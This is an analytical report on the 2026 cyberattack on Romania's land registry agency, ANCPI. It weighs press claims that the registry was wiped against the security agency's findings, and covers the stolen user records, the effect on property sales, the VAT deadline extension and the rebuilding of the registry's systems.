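DNSC's director, Dan Cîmpean, told G4Media in July that the attack was not complex and could have been prevented, bne IntelliNews reported. Its deputy director, Ionuț-Andrei Iacoboaei, similarly told Parliament's IT committees in September that it was "not a highly sophisticated attack". The chain of events mostly supports this view, although DNSC is not a neutral judge. It had been warning institutions about known flaws, and a preventable attack shows that those warnings were worthwhile.

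No step in the summaries required a flaw that was unknown to the manufacturer. The two flaws that Rescana links to particular steps, in the sign-in service and on the source-code server, both dated from 2021. The application server's management interface required no password. The attacker used reused credentials for much of the rest of the attack, and the encryption program was simple. DNSC also matched the attacker's actions to 26 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that attackers have used before. This is weak evidence that the attack was simple, since the catalogue can also describe most sophisticated attacks.

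Still, a beginner could not easily have carried out the attack. In four days, the attacker moved through seven products, worked out what each one offered, disguised a remote-control program and deleted backups. This required experience and some patience. DNSC's judgement is therefore best understood as meaning that the attacker had to invent very little. That is compatible with the severity of the result, which DNSC ranked among the worst incidents in Romania's public sector, according to Actualitatea prahoveană. DNSC blamed the result on weak network separation, poor handling of credentials and the lack of a coherent policy for managing the infrastructure.

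ANCPI could have closed the way in through the sign-in service with an update, but a determined attacker might have found another, particularly when thousands of passwords connected with ANCPI were already in circulation. There is a stronger case that ANCPI could have prevented the destruction on Monday. A separate network for the console, a second factor for administrators and different passwords would each have made it harder to get from the online shop to the virtual machines, however the attacker had first got in. All three together would have been very hard to overcome in a weekend. They would have done less to protect the data that ePay held about its own users, which someone who controlled the sign-in service could reach.

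Money was probably only part of the problem. ANCPI would have had to pay to replace the unsupported console and firewalls and to extend its protection software to the servers. But its staff could have changed reused passwords and put a password on the management interface at little extra cost. They could also have used the existing firewalls to separate parts of the network, at least to some extent, and connected more servers to the existing monitoring system.

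## 14 to 28 July 2026: the reports of an erased registry and what investigators found

On Monday 20 July 2026, six days after the outage began, the cybersecurity newsletter Risky Bulletin reported that a hacker had wiped Romania's entire land registry database. The same day, ANCPI announced that its checks so far had found the property databases unharmed. DNSC's interim report, dated 22 July, supported the agency's finding. DNSC also found that the attacker had taken about two million user records, although its director had recently said that investigators had no evidence of stolen personal data.

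### ANCPI's assurances

ANCPI announced on 14 July that it had suffered "the most serious technical incident in the institution's history", The Record reported. This description did not mention an attacker, but by 16 July the agency had confirmed a cyberattack. It said the incident had not compromised the data in its IT systems, according to Help Net Security, and it expected e-Terra to stay offline until the end of that week.

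The agency could hardly have known this so early, because the investigation had only just begun and the assurance covered everything in its systems, which would include ePay's user accounts as well as the property records. It may not have known on the first morning that it was dealing with an attack, but changing its story within two days made its next assurance harder to believe.

On 20 July the agency said more narrowly that the attack had not affected its technical and legal databases, meaning the cadastre and the land book. Pomaranski points out in *How stolen credentials and known vulnerabilities brought Romania's land registry* that this statement applied only to the checks the agency had completed by then. Pomaranski works for ThreatLocker, which sells security software, and separates official statements from press reports and the attacker's boasts more carefully than most. ANCPI also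 warned that claims circulating about the attack did not come from official sources.

DNSC's director, Dan Cîmpean, gave G4Media a fuller account at about this time. He was certain that the attacker had taken some data, but only a limited amount, and mentioned samples of user credentials and fragments of application code. Investigators had not detected any theft of citizens' personal data or of land book certificates.

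### The newsletter of 20 July

The claim that the registry was erased seems to come from *Hacker wipes Romania's entire land registry database* (Cimpanu, 2026). Catalin Cimpanu is the news editor of Risky Business, the media company that publishes Risky Bulletin. The article opens by stating as fact, without citing a source, that a hacker had wiped the entire database after a failed extortion attempt. Only later does it cite unnamed sources, who describe how the hacker entered with valid credentials, mapped the internal systems, and then wiped "systems and backups".

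Cimpanu's sources gave an account fairly close to what DNSC found. The attacker deleted virtual machines and backup files, and used valid administrator credentials, though not for the first entry. But "systems and backups" is not the same as the land registry database, and nothing in the item justifies inferring the loss of one from the loss of the other. Cimpanu may have heard more from the sources than the item contains, or may have assumed that a hacker who had wiped the registry's systems had also wiped the registry. That would have been an easy mistake to make from outside, since every service that displayed the records was offline.

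The item gave some reason to doubt that the registry had been erased. Cimpanu wrote that the seller had posted employee credentials, internal documents and details of the agency's network online, none of which came from the land registry. Cimpanu also inferred that ANCPI had an offline copy of its data, because otherwise the coming months would have been far messier. A simpler explanation for the agency's relative calm was that nobody had wiped the database.

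According to Pomaranski, the attacker, ByteToBreach, claimed in posts to have taken citizens' data and a full copy of ANCPI's source code, deployed ransomware and deleted backups. The attacker reportedly also claimed to have used a known flaw from 2021. DNSC later confirmed the ransomware, the deleted backups and the old flaw, so the attacker's account of how they got in was more accurate than that of the newsletter's sources. The French site Developpez attributed the erasure of the whole database to the hacker in its headline, but Pomaranski lists no such claim.

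### How the story spread

The technology site Cybernews ran the story, and Slashdot's *Hacker Wipes Romania's Entire Land Registry Database* repeated the Cybernews version. That version closely follows Cimpanu's item, including the restored website and the message that the agency was rebuilding its whole network from scratch. It adds the word "reportedly" and keeps the remark about an offline copy.

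Other outlets dropped the qualifications or added to the claim. Monitor presented the erasure as fact on 21 July. it-daily's *Hacker Wipes Entire European Government Database* did the same. Myra Security, a company that sells protection against cyberattacks, said in its monthly round-up that the attacker had destroyed all the data and the backups. *A Hacker Stole Romania’s Entire Land Registry Database* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, added that the hacker had stolen the entire database before deleting it, though only the text below the headline used the word "allegedly". The Signal newsletter simplified how the attacker got in, reducing the valid credentials to a single stolen login.

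The story was still spreading after the date on DNSC's report. The Greek site iGuRu repeated it on 26 July. The next day, Zazoom's *La storia dell’hacker che ha cancellato l’intero catasto rumeno per ripicca* (2026), taken from the Italian news site Open, said that the hacker had erased the whole cadastre out of spite. These outlets may not have known of DNSC's findings, which were in a technical annex in Romanian. But The Record had reported ANCPI's denial in English on 20 July.

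CMS wrote more cautiously that the attacker had deleted "key data sets", but DNSC's findings do not support this claim for the property records.

The number of outlets adds little to the evidence, because most give the same details in much the same order (valid credentials, exploration of the internal systems, failed extortion, destruction), which suggests that they drew on the same item and the same unnamed sources. Pomaranski considered Cimpanu's the strongest account of the destructive phase but advised readers to treat it as reporting rather than forensics, which was sound advice because no technical report was available at the time.

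Risky Business does not seem to have corrected the story. At the end of August, more than five weeks after the date of DNSC's report, Cimpanu's item still opened with the claim that the database had been wiped. It is unclear whether Cybernews, Slashdot and the others corrected theirs. Rescana, which lists the newsletter as a reference, revised its 20 July account and labelled the change a correction.

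### What the attacker deleted

DNSC counted roughly 100 deleted virtual machines out of 1,083, about 9 per cent. The attacker also deleted backup files, but the published summaries give no figure. According to Agerpres, Anton Rog of the National Cyberint Centre told Parliament's IT committees in September that the attacker had deleted about 1,000 virtual servers. That would be about 92 per cent of the 1,083.

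Agerpres probably didn't mishear or mistranslate the figure. *SRI spune că a anunțat criza de la Cadastru* (Novacovici, 2026), a HotNews article on the same hearing, mentions 1,000 deleted virtual servers in its web address. However, HotNews could have taken the number from Agerpres.

The simplest explanation for the gap is that Rog, or whoever prepared the testimony, confused the number of deleted machines with the total. The attacker listed all 1,083 machines in the virtualisation console before deleting some of them, so both numbers come from the same episode, and 1,083 rounds to "approximately 1,000". No official has confirmed this explanation.

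Rog may also have been counting every machine that ANCPI lost. The attacker both deleted machines and encrypted files on several physical servers, and an encrypted machine without a backup is as useless as a deleted one. If several hundred machines were on the encrypted servers, DNSC's 100 deletions and Rog's 1,000 losses could both be roughly right. This is hard to test because the summaries of DNSC's report do not give the number of machines affected by the encryption.

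A third possibility is that investigators found more deletions after July. DNSC called its report interim, and the hearing took place seven weeks later. But DNSC's deputy director, Ionuț-Andrei Iacoboaei, also spoke at the hearing, and Agerpres reports no new count from DNSC, though a tenfold increase would have been important enough to mention.

DNSC's figure is better because it comes from a written technical analysis that gives both the number of deletions and the total, whereas Rog gave a round number in oral testimony. Bursa, Hulea and Rescana all repeat the figure of about 100, but they rely on the same report, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

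The extent of the outage does not show whether the attacker deleted nine in ten machines. Hulea lists e-Terra, ePay, the register of owners, the property titles, the register of street names, the agricultural register and the public map portal among the affected applications, and concludes that the attack affected the availability of practically the whole network. However, applications depend on one another and on shared services such as the sign-in system, so the loss of a hundred important machines could stop nearly all the applications. According to The Record, ANCPI also kept affected systems isolated until it had dealt with every weakness it found, so some of them may have been offline as a precaution.

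Neither count includes the central databases, which run on separate equipment, so deleting all 1,083 virtual machines would not have deleted the land book.

### What the attacker copied

The largest theft that DNSC described was from ePay. DNSC estimated that the attacker extracted about two million records from the sign-in service's database of user accounts. The records contained names, email addresses, identifiers and password hashes, according to Bursa. DNSC thought they belonged to members of the public and other outside users, partly because many contained private Gmail or Yahoo addresses.

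Romania has about 19 million people, so this could be as many as one person in ten. The true share is probably lower, since some people and firms will have had more than one account.

A thief can often guess the password behind a hash by running common passwords through the same scrambling method and looking for a match. How well this works depends on how ANCPI stored the passwords. Modern scrambling methods are deliberately slow, so each guess takes longer. A good system also adds a different random value, called a salt, to each password before scrambling it, so the thief has to attack each account separately. Bursa complained that the government had not said whether ANCPI took such precautions. Without them, the thief could quickly recover a large share of the simpler passwords and then try them on people's email and other accounts.

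The ePay records do not appear to show who owns which property. But they would help a fraudster write to the registry's customers by name, at a time when many were waiting for news about a purchase.

The attacker also copied source code, which is fairly certain because fragments of it were published. Rescana lists code for e-Terra, the register of street names, the payment system and the mapping applications, while Hulea refers more generally to the code of some applications. Anyone with the code can search it for flaws without connecting to ANCPI's network, and may find passwords that programmers left in it. Bursa objected to the government's plan to restart the applications in their current version and update them afterwards, and the theft of the code is one reason to take that objection seriously.

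The summaries disagree about whether the attacker obtained a copy of the domain controller, which held the staff accounts. Bursa and Hulea both report a completed transfer, based on the command that DNSC found, while Rescana calls it an attempted copy. The command shows that somebody started the transfer but doesn't prove that it finished, and the files of such a machine can be large. ANCPI still had to assume that the attacker had them. Whoever has those files can try to crack the password hashes of all staff and also has the secret keys that the network uses to authenticate users, so changing a few administrators' passwords would not be enough to shut that person out.

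KELA, an Israeli security company, examined the leaked material and found traces of Windows XP, Windows 7 and Windows Server 2003, according to Pomaranski. Microsoft had ended normal support for Windows XP in 2014 and for all three systems by early 2020. The leak also contained employees' personal data, at least one encoded password, and the names of at least 69 group policies, including one called "DISABLE WINDOWS FIREWALL". Group policies are sets of rules that administrators apply to many Windows computers at once.

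CMS lists "disabled firewalls" among the causes of the attack, probably because of this policy. The firewall built into Windows is separate from the network firewalls that DNSC described as outdated, so CMS's claim need not contradict DNSC's. But the policy's name shows only that somebody once created such a policy. As Pomaranski notes, it does not show that the attacker used the policy, and it is also unclear how many computers the policy applied to.

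The seller, ByteToBreach, advertised much more than the data taken in these thefts, offering "internal databases" and claiming to have citizens' data. The ePay records are a kind of citizens' data, but DNSC has not confirmed anything broader, according to Rescana.

### The central databases and the backups

Officials' assurances about the central databases varied in strength, and DNSC's was the most cautious. According to Bursa, DNSC found that the available evidence did not show access to the Exadata system. Hulea adds that DNSC thought the attacker was unlikely to hold data from that system, since the screenshots the attacker published do not indicate access to it. The government went further on 27 July, announcing that the attack had not affected the central cadastral database and that the integrity of the cadastral and land book records was confirmed. In September Eduard Gheorghe, head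 of ANCPI's IT department, told Parliament only that there was no information indicating that the databases had been harmed.

An absence of evidence is only as informative as the records investigators could search. Even if ANCPI had kept ePay's firewall logs longer, they would not have shown a connection from an internal server to the databases. Databases can keep their own logs, but none of the summaries mentions whether ANCPI's did or whether DNSC examined them.

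The attacker may well have been able to reach the databases. e-Terra's servers need a stored password to connect to them, and the attacker had access to most of the agency's equipment and had already decrypted such credentials elsewhere. If the attacker did not access the databases, it was probably more because of other priorities or a lack of time than because of ANCPI's defences.

The evidence against the newsletter's claim that the registry was erased is considerably stronger than the evidence that nobody looked at the records. Staff who connected to the database would have seen at once that 40 million parcels were missing. The agency can also check for altered records by comparing the database with an older copy and looking for the request behind each difference. The government's statement that integrity was confirmed implies some check of this kind, but Bursa's account of the statement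 does not explain the method. Copying or reading records is harder to detect because it may leave no obvious trace. DNSC's finding makes it unlikely that this happened but does not rule it out.

Accounts of the backups seem to conflict. DNSC found that the attacker had deleted backup files, but ANCPI said it held offline copies, and both CMS and Pomaranski say such copies made recovery possible. Hulea lists the lack of immutable backups among the basic gaps that made the attack effective. These statements would be consistent if ANCPI had offline copies of its most important data but no protected copies of many of its virtual machines. That would also fit with the land book being safe while ANCPI had no working application to open it, but the summaries do not list which backups survived.

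If DNSC is right about the central databases, nothing in them needed restoring, and the several versions of the story that credit the offline copy with saving the land registry are mistaken. The copy would have been useful mainly for rebuilding the servers around the databases and as a reference for checking the records.

### The government's statement of 27 July

A day after the government issued its statement, Bursa ran a headline accusing it of "cosmeticizing" the disaster. The newspaper accepted that the assurance about the central database might be strictly correct. Its most serious charge was that the government had used this limited finding to suggest that citizens' data in general were safe, when DNSC's report described the extraction of some two million ePay user records.

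According to Bursa, the statement advised ePay users to change their passwords, especially if they used the same password elsewhere, but did not tell them that somebody had their names, email addresses and hashes. Bursa called the advice an indirect admission and asked whether ANCPI would inform the affected users individually, whether it had notified the data protection authority in time, and whether it had replaced all the administrative credentials and certificates that the attacker might have.

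This criticism seems largely justified. DNSC's report was dated five days earlier, so the government had no good reason to wait for the investigation to establish the matter. Users are more likely to change a password if they learn that a criminal has its hash than if they read that changing it would be wise. The warning was particularly important for people who had also used their ePay password for email, since a thief who can get into someone's email can reset most of their other passwords.

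The government's statement left out the theft. The government could have disclosed it and given DNSC's figure as provisional, since the figure was an estimate in an interim report. The statement did tell people whether their property was still on record, which was what most of them wanted to know. The advice about passwords was also correct and would have protected those who followed it.

Bursa was less fair about another phrase. The government had said that the attackers "encrypted and deleted part of the virtualization infrastructure", and Bursa objected that this hid the scale of the disaster. About 100 of the 1,083 machines were deleted, so "part" is accurate for the deletions. Bursa's better point is that the phrase doesn't convey how much more the attackers had access to, including network equipment and source code.

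ANCPI and DNSC later replied to HotNews and G4Media, not to Bursa. In September, DNSC said the information was already public. That would also apply to the ePay theft, which DNSC had described in its own report. But this is a defence of DNSC's openness, not of the government's press release, which far more people are likely to have seen than a technical annex.

### Whether a single login was enough

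The "single stolen login" explanation fits the events of Monday 13 July reasonably well, and the best argument for it comes from DNSC's findings. ANCPI reused administrative credentials and required no second factor, so one password gave access to critical components. That Monday, one administrator's account was enough to delete any of the agency's virtual machines. Cîmpean also spoke of leaked credentials, and KELA found stolen passwords that may have belonged to ANCPI administrators.

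The phrase does not describe the whole attack, because the attacker was already inside by then. DNSC traced the first entry, on Friday, to a published flaw in ePay's sign-in service, and the attacker collected most of the credentials during the intrusion. Cîmpean's early account gave leaked passwords a larger role but still combined them with known flaws. KELA could not confirm that the passwords it found still worked or that anyone had used them.

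The newsletter's original wording, "valid credentials", is more accurate, since it is true of the later stages and wrong only about the entry. The change to a single login may have come from a loose reading of that phrase, or from confusion with the single point of entry that Hulea and others describe, which was an exposed application, not an account.

An institution that believes the login story will give its administrators two-factor authentication, which is worth doing, but may leave an old flaw open on its public website. The login story also suggests that one careless employee was at fault, whereas DNSC described weaknesses across the whole network that had built up over years.

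### Whether the hacker erased the entire registry

A defender of the headline could point out that ANCPI first described an attack as a technical incident and then gave an assurance about its data that turned out to be too broad, so its word alone should not settle the question. Cimpanu's sources knew that the attacker had wiped systems and backups before DNSC published this, which suggests they were close to the events. The attacker controlled the console and could probably reach the databases. Every application that displayed the records was down, and the agency was rebuilding its network. In September, the head of the National Cyberint Centre told Parliament that about 1,000 servers had been deleted, which is close to everything.

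In the second half of July, the unreachable registry affected notaries in much the same way as an erased one would have. If "registry" means the service that lets people buy and sell property, the attacker did make it completely unavailable for a time.

But the newsletter's headline was about the database, and that claim is poorly supported. Nobody has produced evidence that the attacker deleted any part of the cadastre or the land book. Rog's figure, even if correct, refers to virtual machines, and Cimpanu's sources spoke of systems and backups. DNSC's technical finding also counts against the headline. It deserves more weight than ANCPI's assurances because DNSC had little reason to protect the agency. DNSC's report also listed many of the agency's failings and described the theft of the user records, although that was embarrassing for both the agency and the government.

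The seller's behaviour also counts against the claim. Someone who had copied a whole country's ownership records and deleted the original would have had something extremely valuable to sell, and could have proved it to buyers with a few screenshots of the Exadata system. ByteToBreach instead published credentials, fragments of code and details of the network.

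## July to December 2026: the property market without a registry, and the rebuilding

e-Terra was offline for four weeks, from Tuesday 14 July to Tuesday 11 August 2026. At the pace of sales earlier in the year, that was long enough to hold up more than 40,000 property sales, although most of them could still go ahead later. The outage also ran across a tax deadline on 31 July that could cost the buyer of a new home up to 72,000 lei. Parliament extended the deadline to 30 September, but the extension became law only after the original date had passed.

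### What stopped, and for whom

Notaries could no longer get the extract they need before authenticating a sale. Banks could not complete mortgages, and developers could not close deals they had prepared before the attack, according to an analysis by the consultancy Crosspoint Real Estate, reported in *Atacul cibernetic de la Cadastru lovește piața imobiliară în plină revenire* (Grosereanu, 2026). About 58 per cent of home purchases in Romania involve a mortgage, according to *Romania's residential market slows down* (businessforum.ro, 2026). Cash sales could not go ahead either, because they need the same extract.

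The outage also affected people who had nothing to sell yet. Lawyers at the firm Schoenherr write in *Atacul cibernetic asupra ANCPI* (HotNews.ro, 2026) that cadastral receptions and building permits also stopped. A cadastral reception is the land office's acceptance of a surveyor's file, for example on a new block of flats. Town halls issue building permits, but an applicant has to prove a right to the land, normally with a land book extract. ANCPI's email was also down, so people with pending requests could not contact the agency that way.

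A few sales could probably still go through in the first two weeks, because an extract for authentication was valid for ten working days. A notary who had obtained one on 13 July could in principle have used it until about 27 July. The buyers would then have had a valid deed but could not have registered it until August. The risk from this delay was limited, since nobody else could register a competing purchase during the outage either.

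### How many sales and how much money

On 28 July, money.ro's *Blocaj total la Cadastru* (2026) reported that thousands of transactions were blocked, but gave no count. ANCPI's sales figures from before the attack allow a better estimate. According to Grosereanu, Romanians bought 51,808 properties (flats, houses and land) in June 2026 and 272,657 in the first half of the year. Over 28 days, that is about 42,000 properties at the half-year average, or 48,000 at June's pace.

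The number of buyers affected was lower, because one contract can cover several properties, such as a flat and its parking space. Late July would probably have been busier than usual, though, because of the tax deadline. In July 2025, when VAT on new homes was about to rise for most buyers, there were roughly 66,000 sales. This estimate is based on Romania Insider's *Romania’s real estate market volume slightly up in August* (2025), which gives 53,433 sales for August 2025, down 19 per cent from the month before. "Thousands" is therefore probably much too low for the whole market, but it may be about right for the buyers who stood to lose the lower tax rate, the main subject of money.ro's article.

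The best-known estimate of the cost comes from Forbes România. *Fiecare zi de blocaj ANCPI costă economia 60 de mil. euro* (Giaca, 2026) puts the daily cost to the economy at €60 million, with permanent losses of €220,000 a day. The €60 million appears to be roughly the value of the sales that did not take place. Romanians had been buying 1,500 to 1,700 properties on an average day, so €60 million a day works out to €35,000 to €40,000 per property, a plausible average price for a count that includes plots of land. Most of that money would still change hands once the registry reopened.

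The second figure is less than 0.4 per cent of the first. If it is also a daily amount, the permanent loss over four weeks was about €6 million. It is hard to judge whether this is too low, because nobody compiles losses such as the extra month's rent a buyer paid or the extra month's interest a developer paid.

Some sales may have fallen through. Oana Popescu, who heads Crosspoint's residential business, told money.ro that buyers might give up or look for other offers if the outage continued. Crosspoint also worried that the attack might interrupt what it described as a recovery. Sales of flats had fallen 16.6 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, then risen 2.2 per cent in April, almost 16 per cent in May and over 26 per cent in June. Some of the growth may have come from buyers hurrying to meet the July deadline, in which case part of it would have faded anyway.

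By early September there was little sign of lasting damage to demand. Colliers, another property consultancy, considered buyers' interest "relatively firm", and businessforum.ro mentions the attack only as a disruption to transactions. ANCPI's sales counts for the autumn would be a better test, because they include delayed sales once completed but leave out abandoned ones.

### The tax deadline

Romania raised VAT on new homes from 9 to 21 per cent on 1 August 2025. Buyers who had a contract with an advance payment by then could still pay the old rate if the developer delivered the home before 1 August 2026. Agerpres (2025) reported that buyers had signed numerous preliminary contracts just before the change. Many of these buyers were now waiting for the final contract, and some had left little time for it.

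Crăciun (2026), in *Termenul pentru TVA de 9% la locuințe, prelungit oficial*, sets out the conditions for the 9 per cent rate, which Parliament later kept unchanged apart from the delivery date:

- The home has a usable area of at most 120 square metres, not counting outbuildings, and costs at most 600,000 lei before VAT, including the land.
- It is fit to live in when the developer delivers it.
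- The buyer is a private individual, alone or with others, who has not bought another home at a reduced VAT rate since 1 January 2023.
- The buyer signed a contract providing for an advance payment by 1 August 2025. If the signing was between 3 and 31 July 2025, the buyer must also have paid 20 per cent of the price before VAT by the end of that month.

Suppose a couple who qualify as first-time buyers signed such a contract in June 2025 for a new flat of 70 square metres at 500,000 lei before tax. VAT would be 45,000 lei at 9 per cent and 105,000 lei at 21 per cent, so missing the deadline would cost them 60,000 lei, a little under €12,000. At the 600,000-lei ceiling, the difference is 72,000 lei. A buyer whose flat cost 610,000 lei would have had to pay 21 per cent regardless of what happened at the registry.

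According to Crăciun's *Parlamentul a decis prelungirea termenului pentru locuințele cu TVA de 9%* (2026), the additional VAT is due when the parties sign before the notary, and a mortgage usually cannot cover it. A couple who had put their savings into the advance might therefore have lost the flat as well as the tax reduction.

Some of these purchases were already at risk before the attack. PACT, an employers' association for accountants and tax advisers, had warned that buyers would lose the lower rate if their homes were delivered late, and had asked for another year, according to Actualitatea prahoveană's *TVA de 9% la locuințele noi*. PACT also pointed to the registry's normal processing times. Before a developer can sell a flat in a new block, the county land office has to carry out two successive operations, which together take 30 working days under the normal procedure, and July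 2026 had only 23. A developer who filed after about 22 June was therefore likely to miss the deadline even with e-Terra working, unless the office was faster than usual. The outage extended the risk to every buyer who had not yet signed.

### The extension

Romanian governments often change tax rules quickly by emergency ordinance, but the caretaker government in office in July 2026 could not issue ordinances. On 20 July the acting minister for digital transformation, Irineu Darau, acknowledged that relief would have to come from the government or Parliament, and that the government had limited powers, according to Agerpres' *Digital Transformation minister*. Parliament was in recess, but members had been called back to pass overdue laws connected with Romania's European recovery funding, as Jurnalul's *Mii de români ar putea scăpa de majorarea TVA la locuințe* (2026) explains. Without that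 session, buyers would probably have waited longer for relief.

Daniel Zamfir, a Social Democrat senator, proposed moving the deadline to 30 September. The Senate passed the bill on 27 July by 126 votes to one, according to StartupCafe's *Prelungirea termenului pentru locuințele cu TVA de 9%* (2026). The Chamber of Deputies passed it two days later by 287 votes to one, with two abstentions. Teșcan's *Nicuşor Dan a promulgat legile pentru reducerea preţului carburanţilor* (2026) reported President Nicușor Dan's announcement on 4 August that he had signed it. The bill was published in the official gazette as Law 161/2026.

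The senators knew the law could not take effect before the old deadline expired, so they added a refund. Eligible buyers who signed between 1 August and the law's entry into force would pay 21 per cent and, from 1 October, could claim the difference back from the tax authority. The refund can have helped very few people. Romanian laws normally take effect three days after publication, which here means about 7 August, and e-Terra stayed offline until 11 August. By then even extracts issued on the last day before the outage had long expired. The refund would have mattered if ANCPI had reopened the registry at the start of August.

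The extension was more useful because it gave buyers two more months, while the outage had lasted four weeks. Every buyer still needed a contract from 2025, so no one new qualified. In StartupCafe's article, Loredana Mihăilă of PACT called the beneficiaries a "closed cohort" and denied that Parliament had created a new tax break. The law also extended the 9 per cent rate for town halls that had contracted to buy homes for subsidised renting.

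For some buyers, though, the new deadline was still tight. e-Terra restarted 37 working days before 30 September. If a developer still needed both operations at the land office, which together took 30 working days, the first request had to be in by about 20 August. Surveyors, who prepare the files for new buildings, were not among the first users to regain access to e-Terra. The office may have processed some requests faster, but it also had four weeks of unfinished work. On 17 August, in Curierul Național's *Riscați să pierdeți achiziția unei locuințe cu cotă TVA redusă de 9%* (2026), the lawyer Radu Pavel advised buyers who might still lose the lower rate. Law firms have a commercial reason to draw attention to such risks, but this one seems to have been real, given how little time was left.

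The second deadline was not extended. On the last day, Realitatea.NET's *S-a terminat perioada cu TVA de 9% la cumprărea unei locuințe* (2026) warned that the standard VAT rate would apply from 1 October to homes not yet delivered, even if the buyer had signed a preliminary contract or made an advance payment.

The law did not help the many buyers whose problem was not VAT. Someone buying an older flat from a private owner usually pays no VAT, but could still have a loan offer about to expire or a landlord expecting them to leave. These buyers had to sort out such problems with the bank, the seller or the landlord.

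### Buying without a fresh extract

The extract seems to have had no official paper substitute. bne IntelliNews attributed the standstill to the registry being fully digital. Notaries, banks and buyers therefore had to rely on ordinary contract law.

The safest course was usually to wait and put the delay in writing. Buyers who already had a preliminary contract could agree with the seller on a later date for the final one. Buyers who had just found a flat could sign a preliminary contract, which does not depend on e-Terra. It commits both sides to the sale and fixes the price, but the seller remains the owner, and the buyer has little protection if the seller's creditors seize the flat in the meantime.

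Both parties must agree to extend a contract's deadline. A seller with a better offer might refuse, or claim that the buyer had broken the contract by missing the date. The buyer would have a good defence, since neither of them could have prevented the outage, but might have to argue it in court. Banks could extend a loan offer or let it lapse, but paying out without a notarised mortgage would have meant making an unsecured loan.

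If the parties had gone ahead with an older extract, the notary would have committed an administrative offence. The buyers would have taken the larger risk, because an extract from June cannot show a mortgage or a seizure from early July, and the registry would not have blocked the property for them. The outage had also left earlier applications unprocessed, so someone else might have filed a claim to the same flat on 13 July, and the buyers would have found out only when the registry reopened.

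A private document signed without a notary would have been even worse, since it could serve at most as a promise to sell. A buyer who moved in and paid the full price based on such a promise would not yet own the property and would have to rely on the seller's honesty until August. For most people, waiting a few weeks was a much smaller loss.

### The missed dates and the restart

In the first week, ANCPI expected e-Terra to be back by about that Friday. On Monday 20 July it announced that it was moving its applications to the Government Cloud, the state-run data centres for public institutions, and expected to finish on Wednesday 22 July, according to Pricop (2026), in *Aplicațiile Agenției pentru Cadastru, picate de șase zile*.

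Services were not due to reopen on Wednesday. bne IntelliNews explained that other authorised institutions would first check the applications and data and write a report on their condition. ANCPI would wait for that report before estimating when services could return. Ionescu (2026) reported in *Șeful Cadastrului dă asigurări că „n-a fost spartă baza de date* that the agency's director, Laurențiu Blaga, was asked that same Monday when the applications would work again and did not answer. Darau had no date either.

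A week later, the government's statement on the attack still gave no timetable for recovery, according to Romania Insider's *Romania confirms ransomware attack on cadastre agency, no timeline for full recovery* (2026). At the end of July, the government announced that the infrastructure had been rebuilt and e-Terra moved to the cloud, as Actualitatea prahoveană reported in *Prelungirea termenului de finalizare a cumpărării locuinţelor cu TVA 9%*. This was about eight days later than ANCPI had planned, and e-Terra remained closed for almost two more weeks.

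Refusing to give a date was probably better than giving another wrong one, but it meant buyers could not know whether to extend a contract by a week or by two months. ANCPI might have helped them by publishing the remaining steps and reporting when it finished each one.

The restart began on Tuesday 11 August. At first, only ANCPI's staff, the county land offices and notaries could use e-Terra (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania’s land registration application e-Terra restarted after ransomware attack*). The authorities called this "a first step" towards normal activity. Surveyors, the public and the other users of ANCPI's systems had to wait longer. This order was sensible because notaries and registrars could restart sales on their own.

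Little public information is available about the later stages. Realitatea.NET reported that by the end of September people could again pay ANCPI's fees online. This is significant because the attacker had entered through ePay, but the payments may have been restored by a different route. It is unclear how many of the smaller services, such as the public map portal and the register of street names, were still down in mid-September, or whether all of them had returned by December.

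### Why it took four weeks

Even if the central databases were intact, ANCPI needed new servers for e-Terra and for the services it depends on, including the one that checks users' identities. Engineers then had to connect the rebuilt application to the databases and test the whole system.

ANCPI had offline copies of at least some of its data, which should have made rebuilding easier. But a copy of a server also contains its old passwords and weaknesses, and a copy made after 10 July could contain the attacker's hidden programs as well. Engineers therefore had to inspect each copy before using it or install the software afresh. Darau said on 20 July that ANCPI was working to restore all its data. The minister was probably speaking loosely about the whole system, which would be consistent with the assurance about the databases.

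The agency also had to assume that the attacker could return, perhaps with keys from the domain controller or through a backdoor that investigators had missed. It had to replace those keys before it could safely reconnect anything to the old network. Moving to new infrastructure avoided part of this problem, since ANCPI could restart e-Terra without proving that every old machine was clean.

The announced dates suggest that ANCPI and its helpers spent a little over two weeks on the rebuilding and the move, and almost two more on checks and tests. The second period is hard to assess from outside because the government did not say in any detail what the checks had found. Officials had good reason to be careful, given the danger of reopening with altered entries, but each extra day held up perhaps 1,500 sales.

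Romania Insider questioned the government's statement, asking what leverage the attacker had if the core data were intact. The leverage was probably the outage itself, because a registry that cannot open its records for a month is under a lot of pressure to pay, even if the records are safe. Good backups of the application servers would have reduced that pressure more than another copy of the land book.

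### Old applications in a new data centre

Bursa's objection to restarting the applications before updating them is serious, because moving a program to another building does not fix its flaws.

On 20 July, ANCPI said it would isolate the affected systems and fix their vulnerabilities before gradually restoring services, bne IntelliNews reported. In August, the authorities said they were restarting e-Terra under conditions that specialists had set after checks and tests. These statements are consistent with Bursa's account if the infrastructure was repaired first and the applications were updated later, but they do not specify which flaws ANCPI closed before 11 August.

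The benefit of the move depends on where each weakness was. Applications moved to a properly run cloud no longer rely on ANCPI's old virtualisation console, firewalls and internal network, so the risk from those should have fallen a lot.

Other weaknesses could easily have moved with the applications to the new data centre. The old flaw in ePay's sign-in service was in the software, and engineers might have copied the setting that left the management interface on its application server open. Staff could also have kept reusing passwords. ANCPI had to correct each of these problems separately.

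Limiting the first stage to staff and notaries reduced the danger from any remaining flaws. An attacker on the open internet cannot exploit a flaw in a page that only a few thousand known users can reach without first taking over one of their accounts or computers. That makes the government's choice reasonable for e-Terra in August, since updating a system of that size before the restart could have taken months, with sales at a standstill. But ANCPI had good reason to update ePay before restarting it, because ePay has to be open to the public and the market could do without it for longer.

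## July to December 2026: the suspect, the officials and the law

DNSC's director thinks that ByteToBreach, the seller of stolen data who claimed the attack on ANCPI, wanted money, probably lives in Algeria and does not work for a state. No charges were publicly known by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether Romanian prosecutors have opened a case. The debate in Romania was mostly about who should have prevented the attack. ANCPI took most of the blame, but in November journalists reported that DNSC, the authority that supervises the cybersecurity of such institutions, had never inspected ANCPI.

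### The sale offer and the interview

ByteToBreach offered ANCPI's data for sale on 15 July, the day after the outage began. The news site Public Record revealed the offer, according to Pricop (2026) in *Datele furate după atacul cibernetic asupra Agenției pentru Cadastru, scoase la vânzare*. The Record reported that the advertisement appeared on an underground forum and listed internal databases and the source code of e-Terra. Of the data on offer, DNSC later confirmed the theft of only source code and ePay's user records.

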